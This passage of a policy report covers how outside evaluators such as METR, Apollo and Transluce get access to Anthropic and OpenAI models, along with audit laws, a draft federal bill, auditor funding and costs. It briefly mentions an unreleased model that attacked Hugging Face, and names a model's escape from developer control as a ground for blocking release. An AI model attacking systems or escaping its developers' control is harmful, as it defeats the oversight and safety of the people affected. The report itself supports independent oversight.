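Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team this access (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). METR's study of research speed is separate and had started earlier. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a non-profit research lab. By the end of November, Anthropic's programme was under way, but at least one of OpenAI's pilots had not yet begun.

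The terms of outside checks differ considerably, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and the evaluators' own announcements show.

| Evaluator | Access | Time | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Since October 2026 | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
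| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August 2026 risk report | Under way in October 2026 | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, who see selected models, training data and monitoring records | Four months | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, their raw written reasoning, and selected alignment tests | Six weeks from early December 2026 | OpenAI may request redactions; nothing on models used only internally |

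Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It also can't publish results about internal models, which is a serious limit because one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was never released. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company will see them, but outsiders won't be able to use them to compare OpenAI with Anthropic.

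Apollo faces a different restriction. If an OpenAI employee tells its team that a test went wrong, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. That makes interviews less useful for finding omissions, which is one of the main reasons to hold them. In return, Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, whereas readers of a system card usually can't tell that a question went unanswered. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to describe its working conditions essential.

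Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but concludes that they don't meet Altman's promise. That conclusion seems right based on the published terms.

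These arrangements could eventually produce better comparisons, because METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. For now, it has broad access at Anthropic, while its first alignment assessment at OpenAI covers one large reinforcement learning run. If it finds more problems at one company, the difference may just reflect what it was allowed to examine. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the companies have also discussed preventing evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would stop the same people from examining both companies side by side.

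### From disclosure towards mandatory tests

Bommasani and colleagues wrote in the 2025 California Report that transparency was often not enough without verification. In his essay that year, Amodei asked only for disclosure, but by June 2026 he considered existing transparency laws insufficient and wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. He compared AI models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and wrote that their release "should be blocked or reversed" if they didn't meet high safety standards.

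This is consistent with his earlier view that it was too soon to require interpretability tests, because a law can require a developer to test for a dangerous ability without requiring it to examine the model's internals. But this approach gives disclosure a smaller role, since a regulator that can stop a release doesn't have to wait for customers or staff to punish a careless company.

State legislatures have moved towards audits rather than approval of releases. Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly independent audits from 2028 and sets rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two related California laws from 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry and prohibits anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit, and SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working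 groups on standards for auditors. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system.

An audit against a company's own framework can show whether the company kept its promises, but a company that made vaguer promises will pass more easily. If Illinois's audits are mainly of this kind, two clean audits won't mean that two companies test equally well. Common standards, which California's working groups could supply, would make the results easier to compare.

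In the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its pilots as part of keeping this pledge, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Because the companies choose the evaluators and what those evaluators may see, a company could probably keep the pledge with a much narrower assessment.

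Anthropic has since drafted a federal bill and shown it to members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that large developers would have to test their models for serious risks and publish reports on new ones. Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each developer and its models and have to report certain imminent dangers to the department within 72 hours. These regular reviews would be more useful for comparing companies than the power to block a model, because they would cover every large developer, including those that would never invite METR to review them.

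The blocking power is narrower than a reader of Amodei's essay might expect. The department would have to persuade a federal judge that a model could foreseeably cause a catastrophe in the near term, by SB 53's thresholds (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts' summary doesn't include automated AI research as a ground for blocking a model, although Amodei listed it among the risks to test for and METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold for it.

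The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It could therefore replace Illinois's audits with a national system. That would allow better comparisons if the federal reviews were at least as thorough. The draft is early and private, and Congress is considering competing proposals.

### Who pays, and who is qualified?

Auditors who depend on the companies they audit have a reason to be lenient. Anthropic writes that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture for an embedded evaluation, and the two already run a joint business group. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it could still lose business by publishing a harsh report. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter, reported by Tom's Guide, that embedded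 evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

The Transparency Coalition, which supports mandatory audits, cites financial auditing as a model and Arthur Andersen as proof that a fraud can destroy an auditor. But Arthur Andersen also shows the danger of companies paying their own auditors, since it approved Enron's accounts while Enron was paying it. METR and Transluce avoid direct payment from AI companies, though they accept free computing from them. METR is funded by donations and raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, but donations are unlikely to work for a whole industry. A levy on large developers, like those New York and Illinois already use to fund their regulators, could pay auditors without letting a company choose its own.

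Qualified evaluators are also scarce, and the same few organisations appear in most of the cases above. An organisation that has seen several developers from the inside can compare them, but if METR misjudges something, few others could notice. California's ban on unregistered auditors may make the shortage worse at first. Licensing could still help if it persuades more people that they can make a career of this work.

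### Security, delay and cost

Every outsider with access to a model is another possible route for thieves. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they got no sensitive information but calls both incidents near-misses. Anthropic and OpenAI reduce this risk by having embedded evaluators work on company equipment. Outsiders can also run white-box experiments without taking the weights away. Companies also worry about trade secrets, and secure rooms do less to stop an evaluator from remembering one.

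Delay is a reasonable objection to auditing every model from scratch. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September alone. If each release had to wait for a study that long, either releases would stop or evaluators would have to do shorter studies. Embedded evaluators could do most of the work while the company trains the model, and a yearly audit of the company's procedures needn't hold up any release. A short delay may be worth accepting for a model that could do serious harm.

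Large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones, and Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. According to Baker Botts, the policy proposal behind Anthropic's bill covers developers of very large models only if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly research spending exceeds $1 billion. METR's eleven weeks with two and a half staff equal about half a year of one person's work. Even at $1 million a year per person, that outside labour would cost a company at the $500 million line about 0.1 per cent of its annual revenue. The company's own staff would also have to answer questions and prepare records, which could easily cost more than the evaluators. That burden would fall most heavily on companies just above the line, but those that already keep complete logs of their tests would have much less to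 prepare.
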